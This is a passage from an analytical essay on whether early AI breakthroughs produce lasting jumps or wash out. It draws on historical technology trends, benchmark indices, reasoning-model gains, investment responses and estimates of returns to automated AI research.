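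The first transatlantic telegraph cable is the clearest example of a jump followed by a return to the earlier speed. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on an AI Impacts study of sudden advances in technology. Before 1858, a message from New York reached London by ship in a little over a week. The cable carried short messages much faster, but it failed after about a month, and people went back to ships until engineers finished a working replacement in 1866.

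The telegraph also shows how a jump differs from a head start. Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay the cable, and Grace thinks he may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years. He hardly affected the size of the jump, because a working cable would have been far faster than a ship whenever somebody laid it.

Researchers measure a jump by comparing progress with an extension of the old trend. To measure a head start, they would need to know what would have happened if the idea had come later. In the earlier example of an idea found today instead of in six months, effective compute jumps threefold on both paths, and the paths coincide from month six. Both paths show a lasting jump to a higher trend line, so such a jump is compatible with a head start that washed out within months. A return to the old trend line is better evidence of wash-out, since it suggests that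 something other than the idea, such as the supply of hardware, determines the rate of progress.

### How the choice of yardstick affects the verdict

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of a jump in years. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5, so the new record is 95 years ahead of the trend. The investigation calls a jump "large" if it exceeds 100 years and "robust" if it clearly lies outside any plausible continuation of the earlier data.

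How many years ahead a jump appears to be depends on which trend researchers extrapolate. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships. But the growth rate of naval ships had been rising, and on a curve that accounts for this it was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Apparently nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years. The size of a jump in years therefore gives little idea of how long the lead lasted.

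The size of a jump also depends on how performance is measured. For a message of 140 characters, the 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend. But it was so slow that a ship would have been faster for any text longer than about 1,400 words.

Some measures turn steady progress into a jump because they have a threshold. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later, but it could not cross an ocean. Planes gained speed and range for 16 years without changing the record for crossing the Atlantic. In 1919 a plane flew across without stopping, about four times as fast as the record liner. AI benchmarks can also show a jump when a task takes many steps. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time completes about 1% of the tasks, while a model with 95% accuracy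 per step completes 36%.

In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on two gaming graphics cards in less than a week, won the ImageNet competition for labelling photographs. Its error rate was 16%, compared with about 28% for the 2010 winner and 26% for the 2011 winner. At the earlier pace, that was about four years of progress in a single year. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years, and Grace puts AlexNet only a few years ahead of the trend, though the trend is very short, which weakens any conclusion.

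Two earlier competitions are too few to establish the normal pace. The competitions after 2012 are more informative. Error rates fell to about 12% in 2013, 7% in 2014 and under 4% in 2015. That is a drop of more than 4 percentage points a year, up from about 2.4 before AlexNet. Compared with that later pace, the jump was modest.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century's progress at once. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a ceramic that superconducts at a higher temperature than any earlier material. Another 53 events produced smaller or less clear jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump. About 14% of the progress in an average trend came from such jumps.

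These figures overstate how often technologies jump, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts calls the results a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The data also contain errors, and many verdicts rest on personal judgement. However, Grace would be surprised if more checking added or removed more than three of the ten events.

Jumps were much more common in trends that tracked one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Those 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years' progress, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had two jumps in total, neither of them large. A developer can push a single feature to an extreme, as the builder of the *Great Eastern* did, but overall performance depends on many things at once. If the same is true of AI, individual benchmarks should jump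 more often than general capability does.

Only two of the trends, image recognition and chess, concerned AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years of progress. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. Progress was this smooth even though the Stockfish experiments showed that computers throughout the 1990s could have run much better chess software.

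Grace also noticed that jumps tend to go with changes in the pace of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the ceramic superconductor of 1987, for example, the highest known superconducting temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4. If the pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterward.

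Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The method may also produce part of the pattern. When records are years apart and progress suddenly speeds up, the next record will be well above the old trend line, whether progress jumped in a day or climbed steadily since the last record.

### Jumps that add up to a smooth line

A trend can look smooth even if it consists entirely of jumps. Suppose each new design of a machine triples its performance over two years and then stops improving. If engineers introduce a new design every four years, performance grows by an average of about 32% a year. Over a long enough period, the steps look like a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

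Suppose one design arrives a year early. If the next design still comes on its original date, the flat period between them is longer and the gain washes out. If the early design helps engineers find every later design a year sooner, the whole trend line permanently shifts a year earlier. The trend has the same slope in both cases, so we can't tell from the slope alone which is true.

Optical cables are a rough example of a jump that the trend absorbed. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes successive generations of cable, each with an S-shaped curve in which capacity rises quickly and then levels off. Most new generations required one important invention, but the fourth required three at once, so it came late. Capacity stalled, then grew quickly until it returned to its earlier trend, which continued for at least another decade.

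Particle accelerators went through three such curves between about 1930 and 2010. Each time, gains from the existing design shrank until a new design restored fast growth. Neither technology shows a jump of more than ten years' progress in the AI Impacts data.

The late generation of cable is the reverse case, in which a delay washed out instead of a head start. This suggests that the pace did not depend on when one particular invention arrived. But the delay had technical causes within the field, so we can learn little from it about what happens after a government imposes a pause.

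### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned lab DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed that beating a top professional might take another ten years.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks on 50 graphics chips over about a month, which many laboratories could have afforded. In DeepMind's tests, the version that ran on one machine with eight such chips had an Elo rating of 2,890, nearly 1,000 points above the older program Crazy Stone, which was rated 1,929. A version that ran on 176 chips reached 3,140, so 22 times as many chips added 250 points. The comparison with Crazy Stone isn't at equal hardware, because Crazy Stone used only ordinary processors. Much of AlphaGo's advantage came from using available chips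 that earlier Go programs hadn't used.

Progress in computer Go did not return to its earlier trend. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on four of Google's AI chips, while the older version had used 48. The ratings of DeepMind's programs rose by about 2,000 points in two years.

It is unclear how much sooner Go programs reached AlphaGo's level because of DeepMind. By 2015, several other groups, including one at Facebook, had trained neural networks to predict Go moves. They might have reached the same level within a few years, in which case computer Go today would be much the same without DeepMind's head start.

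### GPT-3 and the prediction of an overhang

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly 160 times as many as GPT-2, according to estimates that Epoch AI collected. The jump came mostly from higher spending. OpenAI made a similar design much larger and trained it on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

That July the machine learning researcher Andy Jones asked in a forum post, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, whether others could immediately train much larger models. The overhang he described was in the budget sense. He put the cost of GPT-3's compute at about $5 million, while the largest technology companies were each spending tens of billions of dollars a year on research and equipment, so one of them could have spent $1 billion on a run a hundred times larger. He expected GPT-3 to set off such projects within months.

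A training run 100 times the size of GPT-3's would take 3.1 × 10^25 operations. Google's PaLM, published almost two years after GPT-3, used about eight times GPT-3's compute. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, or 68 times GPT-3's compute, with a 90% interval of 26 to 142 times. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute. Andy Jones was right that companies would pay for runs 100 times the size of GPT-3's, but the first one of roughly that size took nearly three years to appear.

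The compute used in the largest language model training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and about 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Companies therefore used up the budget overhang at a steady pace instead of all at once. They needed time to buy chips, build clusters and learn to train models of that size, and many of them doubted at first that larger models would be worth the money.

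It is hard to tell whether GPT-3 was above the trend in capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, the horizon was about 2 seconds for GPT-2, about 9 seconds for the model representing GPT-3, and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4. It doubled about every three and a half months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and every six and a half months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. But the uncertainty interval for GPT-2 runs from almost nothing to 8 seconds, so the apparent leap may be an error in measuring one very weak model.

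### Chinchilla and Gopher

Chinchilla and Gopher provide the cleanest test of a new idea at equal compute, because DeepMind trained both models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens of text. Chinchilla used about the same compute, roughly 6 × 10^23 operations, but had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored about 68% on MMLU, a multi-subject exam, and Gopher scored 60%.

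The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores of 104 for Gopher and 111 for Chinchilla. The best score was rising by about 8 points a year then, so the 7-point difference equals about ten months of progress, although DeepMind published the two models less than four months apart.

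The improvement had no visible effect at the frontier. GPT-3.5, which the index dates two weeks before Chinchilla, scored 118.6. PaLM came less than a week after Chinchilla and scored 114.6, with much more compute but far less training text per parameter. A large gain for one developer at a fixed amount of compute was thus smaller than the differences between developers' models. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are uncertain, and the 90% intervals for Gopher and Chinchilla overlap over nearly three quarters of their width.

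Other labs soon applied Chinchilla's lesson. Meta's LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, scored 109 in February 2023, about the same as a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia a year earlier. The idea probably contributed to the trend of 8 points a year, along with many other gains.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, followed by o1 in December.

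Ho and Berg (2025), in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which an ordinary model's compute would have to increase for it to match a reasoning model. They based their estimates on an S-shaped curve fitted to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its actual compute to match o1. Gains for other pairs of models and on two maths benchmarks ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. The reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones, so OpenAI and Anthropic could get most of this gain from machines they already had.

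About half of the 10x gain comes from training and half from letting the model think for longer. Since the gains multiply, each half is about 3.2x. Ho and Berg worked this out from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without extended thinking. With extended thinking, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so it uses more compute for every question.

The estimate is rough because Ho and Berg had few data points and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. They also left out other improvements to pre-training over the same period, which could make the gain from reasoning look too small. The gain varied widely between tasks. About a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning helped little with creative writing or with guessing a photograph's location.

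DeepSeek's models allow another comparison on nearly fixed hardware. Its non-reasoning model V3 scored 133.1 on the index in December 2024. R1, a reasoning model built from V3, scored 139.7 less than four weeks later. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took 6.1 × 10^23 operations, 18% of what V3 had needed. Non-reasoning models were gaining about 6 points a year, so the 6.6-point difference equaled about a year of progress. Ho and Berg caution that DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model, which makes the two harder to compare.

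Reasoning models as a group stayed above the old trend, but OpenAI's lead among them was short. R1 came out four months after o1-preview and scored 4 points higher, though 3 points below o1. By the index's dates, o1 led for about three and a half months, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it. Epoch AI lists that as the second-longest lead of any model since GPT-4, which led for about a year. Rivals might have needed longer to find the approach if they had not learned from o1 that it worked.

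### A break that came before o1

Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the best scores on its index from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the rise in the best score sped up on 8 April 2024, from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, which Epoch AI describes as an acceleration of about 90%. The 90% interval for that date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ends more than three weeks before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

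Epoch AI required the two lines to meet at the break, so its fit cannot show a sudden jump. If there was one in September 2024, the fit would have to spread it over the preceding months by placing the break too early. The early break appears to rule out reasoning models as the cause of the acceleration, but it may only reflect this constraint.

Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to the best reasoning and non-reasoning models, using data to 1 September 2026. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line starts at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line is at 132.6. That 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. The reasoning line rises by about 14.2 points a year and the non-reasoning line by about 6.4, so if we extend the reasoning line backwards, the two meet in early February 2024. If a fit forces the lines to join, a jump in September could therefore easily show up as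 a break that spring.

Some of the early acceleration is real, however. The best non-reasoning score hardly moved from GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), then rose 11 points in a year to 137.6 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Models were apparently improving quickly by then even without reasoning. Some of this gain could be a recovery after a flat year, since GPT-4 was about 3 points above the fitted line when it came out. GPT-4's 90% interval spans more than 9 points, so the flat year is also uncertain.

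The first reasoning models were also close to the old trend. Epoch AI's range for the next non-reasoning record in mid-September 2024 runs from about 127 to 138, and both o1-preview (135.8) and o1-mini (136.6) fall inside it. December's o1 is the clear exception. Its score of 142.7 is above the top of the range and 8 points above the non-reasoning line, or about 16 months of progress at the old pace.

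Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked how well the curve predicted the following months, and repeated this with later dates. On the index, METR's time horizons and a set of maths benchmarks, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

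Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted individual measures nearly as well, so the data do not prove a sudden jump. A single straight line fitted best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine learning problems, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because labs have not trained models for such conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too few to reveal most changes of pace.

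The time horizons show a steeper trend more clearly than a jump. In the data Epoch AI used, o1-preview had a time horizon of 22 minutes, a non-reasoning version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes a month later, and o1 reached 39 minutes that December. Epoch AI's fit, which required the trend segments to connect, estimated a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

The three measures that sped up all concentrate on programming and maths, where a computer can check answers automatically. Labs have trained reasoning models on such problems, so general usefulness may have improved less. Because the measures overlap, they don't independently confirm one another. How much ability a point on the index represents also depends on how Epoch AI's model weighs easy and hard questions, so a line that steepens on this scale could be straighter on another.

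### Whether reasoning training reached its ceiling

If the steeper line came from scaling up reasoning training, it could have been temporary. Labs started with very little compute for such training, so they could multiply it many times over without making the whole run much larger. OpenAI said it used ten times as much training compute for o3, released in April 2025, as for o1, released four months earlier. Analysts took this to refer mainly to reasoning training. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, a report on an Epoch AI analysis, explained that this kind of growth has a limit.

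Epoch AI tentatively estimates that o3's reinforcement learning took about 10% as much compute as its pre-training. If o1's took 1% and the tenfold steps had continued every four months, the two stages would have used equal compute by August 2025. From then on, reasoning training could grow only as fast as total training compute, which had been growing about fourfold a year for the largest models.

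At least one lab may have reached that point on schedule. A slide from xAI's Grok 4 launch in July 2025 implied that the model's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pre-training, though Epoch AI thinks the figure could be anywhere from 10% to 100% of pre-training compute. OpenAI instead scaled up post-training on a smaller model for GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Developers publish so little about post-training compute that it isn't clear which other labs have reached that point.

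The index kept rising at nearly the same rate when the ceiling on scaling reasoning training should have begun to slow it. The best score rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Either labs still had room to scale reasoning training, or better data, better training methods and larger clusters replaced it as a source of growth. The second possibility would resemble optical cables, where a new generation took over as the old one levelled off.

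### A jump, a steeper line or something unresolved

Reasoning models probably produced a capability jump worth about a year of progress, followed by a steeper trend. The compute-equivalent gain of about 10x, the gap between V3 and R1, and o1's distance above the earlier trend all point to a jump of that size. All three depend heavily on maths and science tests, so the jump was probably smaller across everything people use AI for.

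The trend has not absorbed the jump. If we extend the non-reasoning line to June 2026, it reaches about 144, while the best actual score was 162.5. Even if the index had stopped rising that month, the non-reasoning line would have taken almost three more years to catch up. Most of the gap comes from the faster pace since 2024. The jump itself accounts for only a quarter to a half, depending on whether we measure it as the 4.7 points between the lines or o1's 8 points.

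The cause of the faster pace is less certain. Labs introduced reasoning training while they were also spending more on running models and using reinforcement learning for other purposes, and Epoch AI does not separate the effects of these changes. The non-reasoning models of 2024 were already improving faster than before, so the pace might have risen without o1, though perhaps by less.

We also can't tell from the record where capability would be if OpenAI had found the method six months later. R1's quick arrival suggests that other labs would have joined the steeper trend within months, and that most of OpenAI's head start would have washed out. But if those labs tried the method because it had worked for OpenAI, they could have taken longer to join.

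Newer results suggest that progress is still fast but don't establish why. Zvi's weekly newsletter *AI #195* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Fable on the index, but gave no score. The website Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment dated 5 November 2026, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The benchmark trend in that assessment uses Anthropic's own version of the index and includes unreleased models, so it isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's line. METR also said that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

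A measure that leaves out reasoning could help to date the change. Zvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had published the improvement over time in its pre-trained models' perplexity, which measures how badly they predict the next piece of text. OpenAI also asked other labs to publish theirs. If perplexity began to fall faster in early 2024, that would suggest pre-training sped up before o1. If it kept falling at the old rate, the case for a jump in September would be stronger.

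## How money and research respond to an early gain

The wash-out argument depends on the assumptions that companies buy chips on the same schedule whether or not somebody finds an idea early, and that an early gain doesn't speed up later research. If either assumption is wrong, part of a head start can last past the date when someone else would have had the idea.

### Whether cheaper capability leads to more spending

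In his January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that when a new idea cuts the cost of training a model of a given ability, companies typically spend more on training because a smarter model is worth so much to them. Later in the essay he wrote that companies put the savings into smarter models "for the same huge cost we were originally planning to spend".

These two versions affect a head start differently. Suppose a lab has planned a $1 billion training run and finds an idea with a compute-equivalent gain of 2. If it still spends $1 billion, its effective compute doubles but it buys no extra chips, so the gain lasts no longer than before. If it raises the budget to $1.3 billion, its effective compute rises 2.6-fold, and it still has the extra chips after rivals catch up with the idea.

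Amodei wrote that only a company's financial resources limit this process, so a lab that already spends everything it can raise can respond only if the idea brings in more money. Cunningham and colleagues note that labs pay for most of their spending with outside investment, although AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. They say nobody has measured well how a more capable model affects a lab's budget. Amodei, whose own company depends on such investors, gives no figures for this effect either.

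He was clearer about total spending in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. He expected several companies to produce models of DeepSeek's quality very cheaply, while several companies, probably including DeepSeek, spent much more on stronger ones.

### ChatGPT and R1

The human-feedback training behind ChatGPT took little compute compared with training the underlying model. Less than two months after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. An idea can thus attract investment far out of proportion to the compute it saves, because investors respond to products they can see.

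It is much harder to say how much of the investment would have come without ChatGPT. If Christiano is right that GPT-4 would have caught the public's attention anyway, ChatGPT brought the money forward by less than four months. Companies also rarely negotiate a deal of that size in a few weeks, so earlier models may have helped bring it about. Habryka's guess of $10 billion in extra investment equals about five days of the spending four large companies planned for 2026, though it was a much larger share of spending in 2023.

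The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so moving the whole chip production schedule only four months earlier would make installed compute about 50% higher at every later date. This is an upper limit, because public enthusiasm can't bring forward output from factories whose construction hasn't begun.

DeepSeek's R1 at first seemed to push spending down. DeepSeek had reported training V3, the model R1 was built on, for just $5.6 million. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) links that figure and R1's very low price to a plunge in technology shares. Nvidia's fell by about 17%, presumably because investors thought efficient training would mean fewer chip sales. Amodei called the fall baffling.

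Spending on hardware did not fall after R1 came out. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from about $410 billion in 2025. This is good evidence against the prediction that cheaper training would shrink demand for chips, but weak evidence that R1 increased it. Data centres take one to two years to build, so companies had probably committed much of their 2025 spending before R1's release. The totals also include projects unrelated to AI.

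R1 is also a poor test of how investors respond to an idea that arrives early, because the efficiency gain behind it may have been ordinary. Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of given ability was falling about fourfold a year. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind American models from a year earlier, so a training cost eight times lower would have been on trend. He found the episode notable because a Chinese company was the first to show the expected saving. If he is right, investors reacted to a change in who was ahead on cost.

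### How soon new money becomes new machines

A lab can rent up to about $30 million of compute almost immediately, according to Epoch AI. An investment of $30 billion may require new equipment at an existing chip factory, which takes about two years to install, or a large new power plant, which takes two to three years to build. As a rough rule, each tenfold increase in scale adds a year to the wait. Some projects are faster, such as xAI's Colossus data centre, which took 122 days to build.

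Until the new machines arrive, extra money mainly changes who uses the existing ones and what they pay. A single lab can gain a lot of computing power this way, but the world's total stays the same. Some of the money never produces machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

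However, a head start can last even though hardware takes time to build. Epoch AI expects investors to pay for expansion in steps, perhaps tenfold each, and to see how the resulting products sell before paying for the next step. Suppose an early idea lets a lab launch a successful product six months sooner, so investors approve the next data centre six months sooner. If it takes just as long to build, it also opens six months sooner. If each later step waits only for the results of the previous one, every step happens six months sooner, and the early idea gives the lab a lasting head start in hardware. But if one of the steps has to wait for a chip factory with a fixed opening date, the lab loses the six months at that step.

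### If compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model AI progress as driven almost entirely by compute. They apply the equation for software progress given earlier, with the compute that labs use for experiments as the only research input, so the growth of that compute sets the long-run growth of software efficiency. They also assume that labs keep the same split of compute between experiments and training. The growth rate of METR's time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one halves the other.

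The proportionality also requires the time horizon to rise as a fixed power of effective compute. The researchers tested this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used nearly the same methods at every size. A single slope for both families explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how much text each model had trained on. The line flattened a little at the top. The researchers call the results consistent with their theory but not decisive, since they tested only two families.

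They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under that forecast, systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

In this model, a head start in software fades with a half-life that Whitfill and colleagues put "on the order of months". They estimate software progress at about 3.5x a year, so with β = 1 a small lead would halve roughly every six and a half months.

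An early idea can have a lasting effect if it attracts money for hardware. Suppose it persuades investors to give a lab 10% more compute from then on. The lab's training runs get 10% more compute, and if the returns to research are close to 1, its extra experiments eventually make its software about 10% better too. Effective compute ends up about 21% higher permanently, which is worth about a month if it normally grows ninefold a year. Any money that early ideas attract therefore matters most in the model where the ideas themselves help least.

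The model can't show how research responds to an early gain, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that better AI can't speed up research without more chips. The comparison of model families doesn't test that assumption. In an appendix, they add human researchers as an input, and halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But that version bases the growth in researchers on OpenAI's staff, which grew about 1.6-fold a year, and doesn't include AI systems that do research.

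### Estimates of the returns to software R&D

If better software speeds up research, a lead grows when the product of the returns to software R&D and the response of research effort (ε in the earlier calculation) is greater than 1.

To estimate the returns, researchers compare how fast software improves with how fast the effort behind it grows. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be tripling every year, so the returns are ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. Other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) reports a substantial probability of returns above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but describes the data as weak. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adds computer chess to these fields and notes that detailed records of software research over time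 are rare.

One dispute is about the rate of software progress. Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that several estimates assume 3x a year, while its own best guess is 10x. If research effort still tripled each year, a rate of 10x would mean that the returns to research effort rise to ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1.

The newsletter also gives a reason to think the estimates are too high. Existing calculations credit research with all software gains, although some came from running a few scale-dependent ideas on ever larger machines. Cunningham and colleagues report Gundlach's finding as progress of about 2.5x a year at the frontier but only 1.5x at small scale. If labs could no longer enlarge their training runs, the lower figure might be more accurate, which would put the returns at only 0.37.

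That may be too pessimistic. Researchers expected to have large machines, so they had good reason to look for ideas that work well on them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this could explain why progress has favoured large scale. If compute had stopped growing, researchers might have found more ideas that suited the machines they already had.

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measures it by the number of human researchers, while Cunningham and colleagues combine staff with compute. They also quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year but software is not, the returns are below 1.

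### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. With returns of 1, a lead would therefore grow only if each extra point made research more than 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with Anthropic's record. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which corresponds to an ε of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of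 1.4x to 2x, and a doubling over the same 16 points would give an ε of 0.28.

The table multiplies these two responses by the returns implied by different rates of software progress, assuming research effort triples every year.

| Software progress per year | Returns | Product if AI doubles productivity | Product if AI quadruples it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (Gundlach and colleagues, small scale) | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
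| 2.5x (Gundlach and colleagues, frontier) | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3x (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5x (Whitfill and colleagues) | 1.14 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10x (Epoch AI) | 2.1 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

A head start fades in every case except the one that combines the fastest estimate of software progress with the survey result that Cunningham and colleagues doubt most. The speed varies a good deal. One example is an idea worth six months today, with software tripling and effective compute rising ninefold each year, λ = β = 1, and nobody needing to rediscover the idea. After two years, about 1.1 months of the lead remain if research doesn't respond, 1.7 with the smaller response, and 2.6 with the larger one.

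These products are averages since early 2025, and the response has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Other company figures from 2026 also suggest a rise. Anthropic reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also reported that, in a comparison with its staff, Mythos Preview made the better research decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

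None of these figures measures the speed of research directly. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without learning eight times as much about training models. In company tests described in system cards, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but failed most complex debugging problems. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this kind of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because the more agents a lab puts on a problem, the more work they duplicate or lose.

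A growing lead could also be temporary if AI improves only some parts of the work. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on one process and half on another, and AI can improve only the first. Even if AI cut the first process's compute to zero, efficiency would only double. In a note published by METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the effect of more capable models on software progress the most uncertain link in the chain. They don't find overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

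*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar threshold as a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Small improvements compound from one generation of models to the next only if the number is above 1. Fast progress alone wouldn't show that it is, because rapid progress can come from other sources, such as more chips, while the number is below 1. The number can also pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, so a head start could begin to grow without being noticed.

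### Whether compute bottlenecks bind

Much of the disagreement about the future concerns what happens to ε once AI does most of the research. The ceilings on research speed that Forethought calculated come from a standard economics formula, in which the parameter ρ describes how easily labour and compute can replace each other. There is no ceiling at ρ = 0, and the ceiling gets lower as ρ falls further below 0.

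Under the formula, with equal weights on the two inputs, 1% more labour at first speeds up research by 0.5%. After a thousandfold increase in labour with no extra compute, 1% more labour speeds up research by only 0.2% if ρ is −0.2, and by 0.06% if ρ is −0.4, the value for American manufacturing. If better software acts only through labour, ε is 0.5 at the start, so a lead grows only if the returns exceed 2. After the thousandfold increase, the returns would have to exceed 5 if ρ is −0.2 and about 17 if ρ is −0.4, far above any of the estimates.

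But if better software also proportionally reduces the compute each experiment needs, both inputs grow together and ε stays at 1, whatever the value of ρ. Returns just above 1 would then be enough for a lead to grow. So it matters a lot whether small experiments can replace large ones.

Forethought gives other reasons to expect weak compute bottlenecks. Economists find that labour replaces capital more easily over long periods, because firms reorganise production around whatever is plentiful, and fast AI researchers might reorganise a lab in weeks. The economic estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best. Forethought adds that a lab needs only one route to better AI that uses little compute, such as better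 scaffolding or experimental design, so compute would be a bottleneck only if all such routes failed.

Most of these reasons rest on judgement. Forethought settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, a range in which limited compute hardly slows research until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. It puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10–40%. Epoch AI's newsletter leans towards strong bottlenecks but still puts the chance of a similar outcome at about 15%, which is within Forethought's range.

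In such a scenario, a six-month head start could grow for a while, but not indefinitely. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that returns worsen as software approaches the limits of what a given amount of compute can do. Two labs close to those limits would again have nearly equal software.

Money and research could also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI speeds up research and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop. If so, the lead from an early idea would have to last through the research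 loop long enough to affect what companies earn and build.

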